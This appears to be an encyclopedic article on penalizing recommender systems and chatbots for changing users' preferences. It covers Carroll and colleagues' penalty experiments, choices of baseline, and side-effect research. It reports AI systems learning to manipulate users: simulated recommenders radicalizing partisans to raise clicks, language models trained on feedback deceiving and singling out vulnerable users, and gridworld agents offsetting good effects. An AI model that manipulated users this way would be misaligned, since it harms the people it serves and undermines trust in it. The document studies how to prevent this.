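# Penalizing AI systems for changing their users' preferences

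## Why an AI system can gain by changing what people want

Proposals to penalize induced preference change apply to AI systems that serve the same people repeatedly: the recommender systems that choose posts, videos and songs, and more recently chatbots and AI assistants. These systems affect what their users want as well as whether they get it. If designers reward a system for satisfying users, it can score higher by finding them better material or by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. The proposals aim to keep the system from gaining by changing preferences, usually by estimating what the person would have come to want without the system and penalizing the system for the difference.

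### Preferences, policies and horizons

A preference here is a person's ranking or valuation of options at a given time. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they either infer them from choices ("revealed" preferences) or ask people about them ("stated" preferences). According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), online platforms mostly infer preferences from behaviour, having largely dropped ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. Revealed and stated preferences can differ widely. Stanford University (2026) reported a study which found that the "For You" feed on the social network X favours posts that conflict with users' stated values over posts that fit them. The researchers give ranking by engagement as an explanation, since users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

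A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed. A reward is the number it receives for an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. For a recommender, the reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, likes or viewing time. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps that count towards the total. With a horizon of one step, the best policy is to show whatever the user is most likely to click now, but with a longer horizon, a recommendation can also increase total reward through its effect on later clicks.

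Companies have commercial reasons to optimize AI systems for longer-term results. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes predicting short-term engagement as common industry practice, and develops a method that aims for lasting listening habits with a podcast, album or playlist. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to train a recommender on the reward from a whole session. Chatbot developers also consider results beyond a single exchange. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) assessed possible training signals for Meta's assistant partly by whether they correlated with users still being active 8 to 14 days after their first use. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of still being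 active.

People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to any AI system, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show what the system did. Someone who watches far more political video in an election year might have done so anyway. The induced preference shift is the part of the change that would not have happened without the system, and natural preference evolution is the path the person's preferences would have taken without its influence. Formal work defines this path using an inaction policy, which always does nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as influencing someone if it makes the probabilities of that person's possible preference paths differ from those under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. The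 definition includes side effects, so it doesn't require an intention to manipulate.

### What an engagement score leaves out

Suppose a recommender plays jazz for a listener who loves it. A month later the listener has lost all interest in jazz and loves talk radio, and the recommender plays talk radio. Engagement is high throughout, so measuring total engagement doesn't reveal the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that even a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would be "performing well" as long as the user stayed engaged.

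This indifference gives the system no incentive to change anyone's preferences. The system does have an incentive when some preferences produce more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues mention two ways this can happen. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong liking for one type of content may produce more engagement than a mild liking for several. If the listener's taste for jazz was mild and the new taste for talk radio is intense, the month's total is higher because the listener changed.

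### Bob and the conspiracy content

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues defines the incentive precisely with a small example. An AI system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob originally wants the system never to show him such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once his preferences have changed, he wants the system to always show it.

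Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This sounds reasonable, since the person living through the moment is the one who judges it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use this objective implicitly, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time of the click.

The first exposure scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 because by then he wants it. Doing nothing to the original Bob scores 0. Over a horizon of *H* steps, exposing him every time yields −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2).

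| Steps in the horizon | Always expose Bob | Never expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

Influence and inaction score the same over two steps, and influence scores higher over any longer horizon. The exact score for inaction hardly matters. If it were 10 per step, inaction would lead 20 to 0 after two steps but trail 30 to 100 after three.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a defender of real-time reward needs two contested assumptions to conclude that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist: that a person's good is a sum over moments, and that the original Bob and the altered Bob award points on the same scale. One could let the original Bob's penalty grow with the horizon to express how much he dislikes the whole prospect. But the altered Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and there would be no natural point at which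 either should stop.

We can calculate from these numbers which policy training would favour, but not whether the influence is wrong. The same paper uses an identical mathematical structure for a story about a personal trainer app that nudges a tired woman to exercise, and she is later glad of the nudges. Many readers will approve of the app's influence.

A theorem in the paper extends the result to situations with a finite number of states, no randomness and two sets of preferences, original and altered, where some action available to the system switches the person from the original set to the altered one and nothing switches them back. Each reward is scored by the preferences the person has at the time. If the best long-run average reward per step that the system could earn after the switch is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best it could earn without ever making the switch, then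 for a long enough horizon every optimal policy under real-time reward makes the switch.

An AI system can gain by changing a person's preferences because it gives up a limited amount of reward once, then earns extra reward at every later step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because doing nothing restores his original preferences, but the same reasoning applies. The first exposure earns −100, which is 200 less than the +100 an altered Bob would have given. The extra reward is 100 per step, so the system breaks even at two steps. A shorter horizon would remove this particular incentive, though not every kind of influence. The theorem also gives no reason to expect influence where altered preferences yield no more reward than the original ones.

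### Where the worry came from

The best-known statement of the idea is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argued that the way for social media algorithms to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they like. On this account, people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm gains by making views more extreme. Ashton and Franklin (2022), who trace their own work on the problem to this passage, compare it to the observer effect, because a system that learns people's preferences often changes them in the process. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2020), Russell said that changes in preferences are also one of two major challenges for the alternative, which is to build machines that learn and serve human preferences. Russell suggested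 that such machines might learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their views about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) made this worry testable. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, and the score does not distinguish the two. The paper calls an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learning method would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden for years because the training method does not pick up the delayed benefit, until an apparently harmless change to the method reveals it.

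Researchers built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article raised a simulated user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. They trained recommenders with and without population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and replaces the worst with copies of the best. With population-based training, predictions became accurate faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster, even though the performance measure was the same. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak learners fail to find the opportunity to gain by changing users. The researchers built the users' malleability into the simulation, so the result shows how training methods affect malleable users but doesn't estimate how malleable real users are.

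In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied reinforcement learning, which large platforms had begun to use. They drew the causal paths from a recommendation to the reward. In one path, the recommendation shifts the user's hidden opinions, which then affect later clicks. They call user tampering "learnable" when the system can raise its reward through this path. They say a system "exploits" it only if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had not affected the user's later preferences.

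They then trained a simple reinforcement learner on five simulated users, with 30 recommendations per episode from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. By assumption, content from the opposing side pushed partisan users further towards their own. The learned policy for a left-wing user had three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it tested the user with centrist and left-wing items.
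- During the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, which this user rarely clicked.
- In the second half it served left-wing items to a user who had by then become more left-wing and clicked more.

Right-wing users got the same treatment with left and right reversed. The centrist, whose preferences could not change in the simulation, got centrist content. The learner treated users who were not part of its training the same way.

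A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with the best-performing source earned rewards similar to those from tampering. Tampering therefore gained little extra reward in this environment, yet repeated training runs kept producing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a reason for more concern, though they grant that the simulation was highly abstract and is less informative about how tampering would look on a real platform.

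### Three claims of unequal strength

The evidence is strongest that AI systems change users' preferences, weaker that their objectives reward doing so, and weakest that deployed systems have learned to do it. The first claim is easily taken to imply the other two.

The claim that recommenders change preferences at all is the easiest to accept. Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as causes of each other. In their account, tailored recommendations change what people do, and people often form new habits before they come to like them. Experiments on people are needed to measure how large the effect is in practice.

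The claim about objectives is mathematical, and Bob's case and the theorem establish it under the conditions they state. It applies to a real product only to the extent that the product optimizes over a long enough horizon, its users' preferences can be changed, and some of the preferences they could have would yield more reward than their current ones.

The claim that deployed systems have learned to exploit this is much weaker. Russell's passage reads as a description of existing platforms, but in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted the argument in principle and doubted that it described the algorithms of the day. zdgroff reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it should be negligible compared with noise and with the much larger gain from showing people what they already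 want to click. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, which was that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them and radicalizes them as a by-product. The commenter proposed testing this by asking whether training would still select the same algorithm if extreme content did not make people more predictable.

This is nearly Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation, and it explains why the claim is so hard to check. In a simulation, researchers can turn off the users' capacity to change and train the system again, which is impossible with real users. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and in their 2024 paper they still considered it an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

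It may matter little to the person affected, though, whether radicalization was a strategy or a by-product. A penalty on the change itself applies in both cases, which is a good reason to penalize the change rather than the system's supposed aims.

### Charging for the difference

The basic proposal follows from the diagnosis. Before deploying a policy, designers estimate how users' preferences would develop under it. They compare this with a baseline, the path they take as the standard of comparison, and subtract a charge for the gap:

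*score = engagement − weight × distance between the induced path and the baseline path*

Carroll and colleagues set out this approach in 2022 and tried it on simulated recommender users. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the same comparison between a candidate policy and a reference policy, but it limits the influence, whereas the formula above penalizes it.

Bob's case shows that the penalty has to keep pace with the gain from influence for as long as the change in preferences lasts. Suppose the baseline is the Bob who never sees the content, and the system is penalized for every step at which his preferences differ from that baseline. At 100 points per step, the penalty cancels everything the system gains from the altered Bob, but the initial −100 remains, so influence loses at every horizon. At 50 points per step, influence wins once the horizon exceeds three steps,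 and at 99 it wins once the horizon exceeds 101. With a single penalty of 1,000 points, influence wins once the horizon exceeds twelve steps.

Comparing Bob's preferences with those he would have had otherwise, instead of those he started with, avoids penalizing the system for changes it did not cause. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. They consider the first often preferable, because people also change in response to good arguments and evidence. However, designers have to estimate the baseline, because it never occurs while the system is running. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who develops an interest in politics unprompted. A recommender that relied on an outdated model of this user's tastes would keep withholding the political content the user now wants.

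## A penalty tested on simulated recommender users

The extended abstract *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) introduced the penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated users. It described the penalty in terms of a "safe policy", a recommender whose effects on users the designers are prepared to trust. The full paper appeared in July 2022 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The experiment is early and small, and training a recommender took less than half an hour on a laptop. But it covers every step, from inferring preferences to training a recommender with the penalty, so its weak points are fairly easy to find.

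Calculating the penalty requires a user's current preferences and the preferences the same user would have had otherwise, and no platform records either.

### From logged choices to predicted preferences

The paper represents a user's preferences as a vector, or list of numbers, and each item of content as a vector with the same number of entries. Engagement is the dot product of the two, which is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A user with preferences (1, 0) has an engagement of 1 with item (1, 0), 0 with item (0, 1) and −1 with item (−1, 0). In the experiments, every vector has two entries and a length of 1, so preferences and items are points on a circle and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. In their conference slides, Carroll and colleagues illustrate such a range of preferences with one that runs from sensationalized news to dry journalism.

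The method infers preferences from users' picks by assuming that people choose according to the conditional logit model. In this model, the probability that a user picks an item is proportional to the item's share of the slate (the selection on offer) multiplied by *e* to the power of β × engagement. β sets how reliably people pick what they like. If a slate holds equal amounts of two items, one with engagement 1 and the other with engagement 0, the user picks the more engaging one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 4.

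Some assumption like this is hard to avoid, because someone who often picks the second-best item may have weak preferences or may choose carelessly, and the clicks look the same either way. Carroll and colleagues also point out that earlier simulations assumed a lot more, since their designers specified by hand how preferences change.

Here a neural network learns how preferences change from the logs:

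1. The network takes in a user's slates and choices up to some point and outputs probabilities for the user's next preferences.
2. The choice rule combines these probabilities with the next slate to predict what the user will pick.
3. Training compares the prediction with the actual pick and adjusts the network.

Training doesn't require a record of users' preferences. The network learns whichever preferences best explain the users' picks, given the assumed rule. The researchers acknowledge that different preferences could explain the same picks equally well. This caused little trouble in the simulation, where they limited the network's output to a mixture of bell-shaped curves around the circle.

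To predict the effect of a new recommender, designers use the network to simulate its users. The recommender produces a slate, the network predicts a pick, and both are added to the history from which the recommender produces its next slate. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how a whole population's preferences would develop before anyone has used the new system. The predictions may be less accurate for a new recommender because it will produce histories that never occurred under the old ones. Using logs from many different recommenders reduces this problem.

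Estimating the baseline takes more work because, by the time a platform has logs on a user, its old recommender has already influenced them. So a second network estimates the user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have developed under the baseline recommender. The third network's predictions were somewhat less accurate than the other estimates, probably because they start from estimated preferences and concern a recommender the user never had.

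### Safe shifts and the penalized score

In the paper's method, designers name some preference changes they are willing to trust, called safe shifts, and penalize the system for departing from them, without trying to define a bad change. The stated philosophy is that "we don't know what good shifts are", but that staying close to trusted ones should keep things from going too badly. One drawback is that the method also penalizes harmless or welcome changes that nobody thought to list.

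Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. The first is no shift at all, so the comparison is with the user's initial preferences. They call this proposal "very crude" and warn against optimizing for it alone, because the resulting system would act to keep people as they are. The second is natural preference evolution, which they approximate by how preferences would change if users got random slates instead of ones chosen by the recommender.

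The distance from a safe shift, *D*, compares two engagement scores for the items the user actually picked:

*D = engagement under induced preferences − engagement under safe preferences*

The paper adds this up over all time steps and takes the expected value. For the jazz listener who comes to love talk radio, the two tastes can be written as (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the recommender now plays talk radio, engagement is 1 under the new preferences and 0 under the initial ones, so *D* is 1 at every step. In this case, *D* measures the engagement that exists only because the preferences changed.

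Let *E* be total engagement under the preferences users have at the time, *I* the engagement the same items would get under initial preferences, and *N* the engagement they would get under natural preferences. With penalty weights *a* and *b*, the penalized score is

*score = E − a(E − I) − b(E − N)*

and collecting the terms gives

*score = (1 − a − b)E + aI + bN*

So subtracting the penalties from engagement is the same as mixing three scores for the same items. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight. That requires 1 − *a* − *b* = *a* = *b*, so each penalty weight is 1/3. They trained on the plain sum *E* + *I* + *N*, which is three times the penalized score and therefore ranks recommenders in the same order. (The pseudocode in the appendix adds *D* where it should subtract it. This looks like a misprint, since adding *D* would reward the very shifts the method is supposed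 to discourage, and the derivation just below it subtracts.)

At every step after the first, showing Bob conspiracy content scores +100 by his current preferences and −100 by his original ones. If his natural preferences are the same as his original ones, the mixed form with equal weights gives (100 − 100 − 100)/3, or about −33 per step, so influencing him is the worse choice at every horizon. Penalty weights that add up to one half subtract 100 points per step, just enough to cancel the gain. With lower penalty weights, influencing him is again the better choice if the horizon is long enough.

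### A change of taste that earns a bonus

*D* can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a user's preferences move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while the system keeps showing item (1, 0). Engagement is 0 under the new preferences and would have been 1 under the old ones, so *D* = 0 − 1 = −1. Subtracting *D* then raises the system's score, even though the user's preferences have changed completely.

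The penalty weight determines whether the bonus is large enough for the system to gain by changing a user's taste. Suppose the only baseline is the user's initial preferences, with weight *a*. The system scores 1 point per step when it shows item (1, 0) to a user whose taste hasn't changed. With a user whose taste has changed, it scores 0 for engagement plus a bonus of *a*. Changing the user's taste therefore scores higher only if *a* is above 1. If a designer noticed some remaining manipulation and raised the weight to 2, the system would score 2 points per step for putting people off what they used to like, compared with 1 for leaving them as they were.

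With two baselines, the same limit applies to *a* + *b*. The limit is easy to see in the mixed form, where the weight on current engagement, 1 − *a* − *b*, turns negative once *a* + *b* exceeds it. In the experiments *a* + *b* is 2/3, which is below the limit.

*D* can also be zero when preferences have moved a long way. Engagement is 0.5 whether a user's preferences are 60 degrees to one side of an item or 60 degrees to the other, so moving the user between these positions shifts their preferences by 120 degrees with no penalty. And because *D* adds up signed differences, a positive difference at one step can cancel a negative one at another.

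Carroll and colleagues note that designers could easily substitute a different distance. The obvious fix is to square the difference between the preference vectors themselves. For the move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), this gives 1 + 1 = 2, whatever the system is showing. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) uses a squared penalty in a mathematical model of opinions on a social network. Its baseline is the set of opinions users would settle on without the recommender. The design rewards agreement between recommendations and opinions, as a stand-in for engagement, and also penalizes polarized opinions and heavy exposure to recommendations.

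Squaring closes the loophole but doesn't guarantee that the penalty is strong enough. Consider one user and one topic, with opinion *x*, recommendation *r* and a baseline opinion of zero. The system minimizes a cost of the form

*cost = −e·x·r + q·x² + c·r²*

where *e* is the weight on engagement, *q* the combined weight on deviation and polarization, and *c* the weight on exposure. Doubling both the opinion and the recommendation quadruples every term, so the penalties do not automatically overtake engagement as opinions become extreme. Everything depends on the weights. The cost is positive for every combination other than zero only if *e*² is less than 4*qc*. With *q* and *c* both equal to 1, the engagement weight has to stay below 2.

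Mariano and Frasca prove a version of this condition for many users and topics, and show that when designers reward engagement too heavily, opinions can grow without bound or no optimal recommendation may exist. An extended version, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion. Similar failures are still possible with this penalty, including recommendations that are optimal under the stated objective but leave opinions unstable. The results in both papers are about a model, and neither paper reports a test on platform data.

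### Simulated users who can be moved

Carroll and colleagues simulated users so that they would know the users' true preferences and could check whether the method recovers them correctly. They adapted an economic model in which people drift towards convenient preferences. At each step, a simulated user predicts future slates and tends to adopt preferences that would make those slates engaging. Engagement under the user's current preferences still gets 90% of the weight in this choice.

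The simulated users expect future content to be more skewed than the current slate. If 60% of a slate is one type of content and 40% another, a user expects about 77% of future content to be the first type. A recommender can therefore shift these users' preferences by filling its slates with one type of content.

The simulated users also produce more engagement at some preferences than at others. Users who reliably pick items they like produce more engagement, and this reliability, β, peaks at two points on the circle of preferences. It is 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees, and both points act as attractors. Users start with preferences around 130 degrees. Those who see random slates drift mostly towards 80 degrees, 50 degrees from where they began, but a recommender would gain more engagement from users at 270 degrees, 140 degrees away in the other direction.

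The logs contained 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each. The researchers trained the networks on 7,500 of them and kept 2,500 to check the predictions. Half of the logs came from a recommender that chose at random among slates concentrated on one type of content. The other half came from one that showed an even mix of all types 80% of the time. The random baseline also shows an even mix, so roughly 40% of the logged steps took place under baseline conditions. The researchers chose this setup to represent a platform whose past recommenders had been similar to the baseline. A platform that has rarely shown random content would have much less relevant data for estimating natural preferences.

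They then trained four recommenders, each of which could choose among six kinds of slate. Two optimized over a long horizon, and two were "myopic", meaning they considered only the next step. One recommender of each type had the penalty. They evaluated each recommender over 1,000 simulated runs.

### Results when the true preferences are known

In the first experiments, the researchers used the simulation's true rules of preference change for both training and evaluation, so errors in the learned user model could not affect the test of the penalty.

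| Recommender | Engagement (*E*) | By initial preferences (*I*) | By natural preferences (*N*) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the highest engagement by shifting users' preferences away from their initial ones and into one small region of the circle. The items those users ended up choosing had about zero value under their initial preferences and negative value under their natural preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised the combined score to two and a half times its former value.

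The myopic recommender without a penalty shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less far. So a system can change users' preferences without planning ahead, as a side effect of showing them what they are likely to click.

Adding the penalty to the myopic recommender also raised its engagement, from 5.71 to 6.20. We can't conclude much from this increase, because a myopic system doesn't plan for the total over a run, and Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of such systems under the penalty as "somewhat arbitrary". The engagement lost by using a penalty depends on which system the platform would otherwise use. The penalized long-horizon system gets 30% less engagement than the unpenalized long-horizon system and about 8% less than the unpenalized myopic system.

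Negative distances did occur in the simulation. The penalized long-horizon recommender scored 5.28 by users' current preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones, so its *D* from the initial preferences was −0.93. Its users' preferences did change, and the items it led them to choose suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. The penalty term rewarded the system for this. *D* from natural preferences was positive, at 0.71.

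The rise in the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 mostly shows that the training worked, because the penalized recommenders were trained on that score. Showing that users were better off, or even that they changed less, would require a measure left out of the training objective. The paper's plots give some evidence that users changed less, since preferences under the penalized long-horizon system look closer to the initial and natural ones. The experiments use only equal weights, so they don't show whether a lighter penalty would have prevented most of the shift while reducing engagement less.

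Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property. Their simulated users also have to pick something from every slate and can't close the app, so a recommender that shows them unappealing content loses some engagement but never loses the user. The 30% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real product.

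### Results with a learned user model

Real designers would not know users' true preferences or the true rules by which those preferences change, so in the second set of experiments the researchers trained long-horizon recommenders on the learned user model instead. They then calculated the combined score twice, once from the true rules and once from the learned model's estimates.

| Long-horizon recommender | True combined score | Estimated combined score |
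|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained on learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender trained only on the learned model. The recommender reached a true combined score of 15.52, close to the 16.05 possible with access to the true users. Engagement also fell less, by about 14% (from 6.40 to 5.48).

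The estimates were less reliable for detecting harm. They correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one under both kinds of training. But the unpenalized system trained on the learned model had an estimated score of 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. Measured by natural preferences alone, its estimated score was +1.48 and its true score was −1.83. The estimated gap between the penalized and unpenalized systems was only about two thirds of the real one.

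These errors are largest for the systems that designers most need to catch. This may be because an unpenalized recommender leads users into histories that rarely appear in the logs, where the network has to extrapolate. Such estimates would be safer for choosing between candidate recommenders than for setting a threshold for acceptable harm. A rule that flagged any system with a negative score by natural preferences would have passed both unpenalized long-horizon recommenders using the estimated scores, but flagged both using the true scores.

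The researchers also gave the network incorrect values of β to test the effect of assuming the wrong choice rule. Its preference estimates remained close to the best achievable with full knowledge of how preferences change, though they got worse as the errors in the rule grew. Less accurate rules also predicted users' choices less well. Because a platform can observe those choices, it could use them to compare candidate rules and discard the bad ones.

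Even with a good choice rule, what the method calls preferences would differ from what people ordinarily mean by the word. The vectors explain what someone picks at a given moment, so they do not represent a person's lasting wish to read less sensational news if that person keeps clicking on it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and also expect real preferences to depend on people's beliefs about the world, which could take far more data to learn.

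### Later work on real data and language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of this penalty on real users or language models, though several later papers address parts of the problem.

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) measured preference shifts in a user model fitted to logs from games released by the Chinese company NetEase. It compared a policy trained to maximize clicks with one that ranked items by users' initial preferences. The click-maximizing policy had a higher click rate (55% against 44%), but 57% of its clicks went to users' initial favourites, compared with almost 100% under the other policy. It also produced a measured preference shift about a fifth larger (0.77 against 0.65), so most of the shift occurred even when the recommender followed users' initial preferences.

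They also trained six ordinary recommenders on logs collected by the click-maximizing policy. These produced at least 85% of the additional preference shift but at most half of the additional clicks. A recommender trained on an earlier one's logs could therefore pick up its tendency to change users' preferences, without the platform getting much of the commercial benefit. The users are still simulated, but their behaviour comes from real logs instead of rules chosen to reward manipulation, so this is better evidence that ordinary recommenders can shift preferences than the 2022 penalty experiment provides. The study measures the shift but does not train a recommender to avoid it.

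Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, designed recommenders around a trade-off between clicks and harm. Their model accounts for how recommendations change users' interests, including their tendency to consume harmful content. In a simulation of movie recommendations that started from real data, their policies did better than the alternatives on clicks and harm together. But designers first have to decide which content is harmful, a judgement that a penalty on preference change is meant to avoid.

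For language models, the closest experiment is by Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The countermeasures they consider are continued safety training and using other language models as judges to filter out problematic outputs. Neither compares users' preferences with those they would otherwise have had.

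A designer who monitored only the average of *D* across users could easily miss this kind of targeting. If *D* were 5 for the vulnerable 2% and 0 for everyone else, the average would be 0.1. A penalty applied to each user's history during training would avoid this problem, because the system would incur the full penalty for every user whose preferences it changed.

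## Choosing the preferences to compare against

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022 compared users' preferences with both their initial and their natural preferences. They didn't fully trust either baseline, and described the mixture as "hedging our bets". Designers could choose several other baselines, and the choice determines what counts as a fault. A system that has no effect on a person does very well under some baselines, but under others it does worse than a system that changes the person a great deal.

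Researchers who study side effects face the same choice. They want an AI system to do its task without needless damage. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the penalty into a baseline, which is the state of the world to compare with, and a measure of how far the actual state departs from it. The penalty on preference change has the same form, with a person's preferences in place of the state of the world.

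The penalty is weighted so that a system can still cause intended effects. It can break eggs to make an omelette because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. But it should walk around a vase if breaking it would save only a few steps.

### Initial preferences

When the baseline is a person's initial preferences, the system loses points whenever their current preferences differ from them. This baseline doesn't require predicting what would have happened otherwise, and it protects people who want someone to hold them to a decision. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The assistant should refuse, according to her initial preferences.

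The trouble is that this baseline also counts changes the system didn't cause, so the system can score higher by preventing them.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent pushed the sushi off the belt under two of the three measures of departure, because nothing can restore an eaten dish. The third measure was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it had no effect. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone, so the penalty made the behaviour worse. They call this failure interference, which means that the agent stops a change that would have happened anyway.

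An AI system trained to satisfy a user's initial preferences could do harm by interfering with how those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts talking to a therapy chatbot, but who would have come to question them in time. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences may encourage those patterns. Or suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the interaction begins, and later returns by chance to the views he held before that. The best policy according to his initial preferences is to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, which is a case of reward lock-in.

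Designers also have to decide when the interaction began. For someone who joined a video platform at 13 and is now 30, their preferences on the day they joined would be an unreasonable baseline. Resetting the baseline every year avoids this, but then each new baseline includes the system's influence from the year before. Carroll and colleagues see the same problem with retraining a system on fresh feedback. Once the system has locked in someone's preferences, that person may say they want to stay as they are.

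### Preferences under inaction

An inaction baseline tracks how a person's preferences would change if the system did nothing. Changes caused by friends, age or the news appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so the penalty counts only the changes the system adds, whether good or bad. In the sushi world, every penalty with this baseline produced nearly the best possible behaviour.

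"Doing nothing" could mean that the system never existed, or that it is switched on and takes no action. Krakovna and colleagues mention both definitions and use a policy that takes no action. The two definitions are similar for a robot in a room but very different for a recommender. A recommender that takes no action shows a blank page. If it had never existed, its users would have spent that time on television, books or a rival app that was also changing what they want. Designers must also decide whether to imagine the system missing for one person or for everyone, because people pick up tastes from friends who use it.

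The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo a good effect in order to return to the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another gridworld, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end unless the agent takes it off. The agent earns 50 points for doing so. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent can lose points for it at every step. Under most of the measures tested, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

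A system benefits from offsetting a preference change only if its reward comes early. Suppose a fitness app earns its reward when a user finishes an eight-week course. On a scale from 0 to 10, the user's liking for exercise is 7 after the course, but would have faded to 2 without the app. The app now loses points every week for this gap of 5 and earns no further reward to balance the loss, so it gains by putting the user off exercise again.

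A recommender that earns reward from every click is less likely to do this. If the extra clicks from a changed taste are worth more than the continuing penalty, the recommender has no reason to reverse the change. If they are worth less, it had little reason to cause the change.

Some measures in the vase world avoided offsetting because they counted only losses the agent couldn't reverse. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty and had nothing to offset. A preference penalty of this kind would ignore any reversible change in a person's preferences, however large, and designers would have to predict which changes are reversible.

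### One step at a time

Krakovna and colleagues favour a stepwise inaction baseline, which they adapted from earlier work. At each step, the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, given everything that had happened before. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward. From then on the intact vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would be a new departure from the baseline. Combined with a measure sensitive to the amount of damage, the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting in the experiments.

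The method needs an addition to handle delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline also contains a broken vase. The method therefore simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing from now on. One starts from the actual state and the other from the state the agent would have reached by skipping its last action. The difference between them is the delayed effect of that action.

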